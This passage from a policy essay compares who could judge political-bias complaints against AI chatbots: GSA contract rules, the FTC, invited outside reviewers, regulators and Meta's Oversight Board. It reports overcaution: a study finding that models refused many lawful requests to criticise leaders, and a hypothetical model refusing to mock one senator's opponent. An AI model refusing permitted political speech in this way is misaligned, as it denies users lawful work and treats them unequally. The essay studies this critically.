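The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, tried to go further. Its June 2026 draft required contractors to "ensure" that their models followed the principles. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) write in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the government could test the models without warning and keep its benchmarks secret unless it used the results against a contractor. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the draft.

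The final clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that it dropped most of the neutrality wording and requires contractors only to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. But the government may still test a model for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It can also suspend the model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. According to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service.

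This recreates part of the FCC's problem, because officials who answer to the president apply a loose standard and can suspend a model without first proving it is biased. The threat is smaller, because a developer can sell to the public without a federal contract. But few developers would want to maintain one political personality for the government and another for everyone else, so terms written for federal offices could change the model that ordinary users get. The government could reduce the danger by publishing its tests and giving reasons for each suspension.

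The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could affect the models the public uses more directly. In July 2026 it was taking comments on a proposed policy about state laws that make developers alter "truthful outputs" (FTC, 2026). EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected that training a useful model requires choices that reflect human values, so there is no purely factual version for an agency to protect. Simulating a senator's manner also requires such choices, so there is no purely factual version of that either.

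### Outside reviewers

In April 2026 Anthropic said it was reviewing how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. It named three groups it was working with: The Future of Free Speech, at Vanderbilt University; the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank; and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in decisions about AI. By early December the groups had apparently published no results.

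One of the groups, The Future of Free Speech, had already assessed chatbots on its own. Its *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025) announced a study of how eight popular chatbots handled lawful but controversial requests. The study suggests what the group might look for, but it came out six months before Anthropic announced the review.

Anthropic chose the groups and describes them as a source of feedback. It gives no sign that they can order a change, delay a model or make the company publish their findings. *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, an article in the conservative Daily Signal, objected that the partners receive money from left-leaning donors. A representative of one partner replied that its work shapes its funders' thinking about AI, "not the other way around". A group's donors do not prove that it is biased, but reviewers whom half the audience distrusts will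 settle few arguments. It would help if politicians of both parties could each nominate a reviewer.

Reviewers can also test models without being invited. In July 2026 Meta's Oversight Board published a study of how models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI responded to requests for flyers and poems that criticised leaders and governments. The web version of *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet against President Trump or King Charles III but not against Thailand's king or China's leader.

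Anthropic's published even-handedness scores mostly concern American politics, so they could easily miss that difference. An outsider can notice a gap by asking about politicians the developer did not think to test. But the Board has no power over Anthropic and could only publish its findings.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board has power over Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. It has 20 members from various countries and professions, and Meta funds it through a trust. Users who have exhausted Meta's appeals can ask the Board to take their case. By contract, Meta must obey the Board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up. Meta must also respond to the Board's policy recommendations, but can reject them.

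In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a video in which a clone of a Labour councillor in Scotland said that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". The councillor and another person reported it. Meta's systems did not send it to a human reviewer, even after both had appealed. The other person then appealed to the Board, which selected the case in May 2026. Meta looked again and decided that the video broke no rule and did not need an AI label.

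The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) overturned that decision on 17 September. A majority found the video was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes. A minority thought that the video was aimed at the politician's supposed views and that political speech deserved more protection.

The Board ordered the video removed because of its hate speech, not because of what it did to the councillor. The majority thought the fabricated quotation alone would have justified a "High Risk AI" label but not removal. The Board also found no breach of the bullying rules, which give public figures less protection. A fake without hate speech, such as one in which she promised to close a library, would probably have stayed up.

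The case took ten months from posting to ruling, longer than most election campaigns. The Oversight Board also chooses which appeals to hear, and its *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026) says it favours appeals that could affect many users or raise important questions. Most local politicians with a similar complaint will therefore never get a ruling. But the Board gave reasons for its decision and recorded the dissents, and the decision was binding on a company that had twice refused to act. No AI developer in this comparison has given an outside body that much power over its chatbot.

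### One complaint before five judges

Suppose a senator's staff ask a chatbot 50 times for a comic monologue that mocks her, and 50 times for one that mocks her opponent. It writes 47 about her and only 12 about him, and she complains that it treats them unequally. Her staff could gather such evidence in an afternoon.

The gap may have an innocent cause. Perhaps the opponent recently had a stroke and the model has learned not to joke about sick people. A judge would then have to decide whether his illness excuses every refusal or only refusals to joke about the stroke.

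The developer could investigate fastest. It could repeat the test with more politicians, find out whether the word "stroke" triggers the refusals, and correct the standing instructions within days. If the fault came from training, the fix might have to wait for the next model. The developer might also end the complaint by stopping the model from mocking anyone. A senator who sits on a committee that oversees AI will probably get a quicker answer than a challenger.

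A regulator like Ofcom could demand the developer's records and order a correction. Under a "due" standard, it would consider the purpose of the monologues and the model's answers as a whole, so it might accept some difference between the two politicians. But a dispute over its ruling could easily continue after the campaign ended. Ofcom ruled on Rees-Mogg's 2023 programmes in March 2024, and the court quashed the ruling almost a year later.

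The federal government could immediately suspend its own use of the model, but the senator could not force it to, because Trump's order gives outsiders no enforceable rights. She would need a sympathetic official, and would be more likely to find one if she belonged to the president's party. Suspension also would not change what the version the public uses wrote about her.

Outside reviewers could repeat her staff's test with new requests and publish the result, perhaps within weeks. Their report would embarrass the developer if it confirmed the gap and help it if the gap disappeared, but the reviewers could not require the developer to fix the problem.

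Meta's Board decides whether one post should stay up. An appeals board modelled on it would instead need the power to order a new test and a correction, because no single monologue proves the senator's complaint and the board cannot restore a monologue that the model never wrote.

| Judge | Speed | Evidence | Remedy | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Days, or longer if it must retrain | Everything, including training data | Can repair the model directly | Its own interests and powerful politicians |
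| Regulator like Ofcom | Months, or years with an appeal | What the law lets it demand | Binding orders and fines | Ministers who appoint its board |
| Government as customer | Immediate if officials want to act | Its own tests and the vendor's documents | Suspends federal use only | The president's party |
| Outside reviewers | Weeks to months | Public tests, plus anything the developer shares | Publicity | Donors, and the developer that invites them |
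| Appeals board | Months under Meta's system | The complaint and the developer's answers | Binding if a contract makes it so | The company that funds it |

The senator should probably go to the developer first, because only the developer can repair the model quickly. If it refuses, she needs another way to pursue her complaint, which a developer could provide by contract, without any new law. It could let a candidate take her evidence to an outside panel if she has received no satisfactory answer within a week, and agree in advance to retest the model on requests the panel writes. The panel would need a shorter deadline during a campaign, and it should hear the challenger's complaint on the same terms as the senator's.
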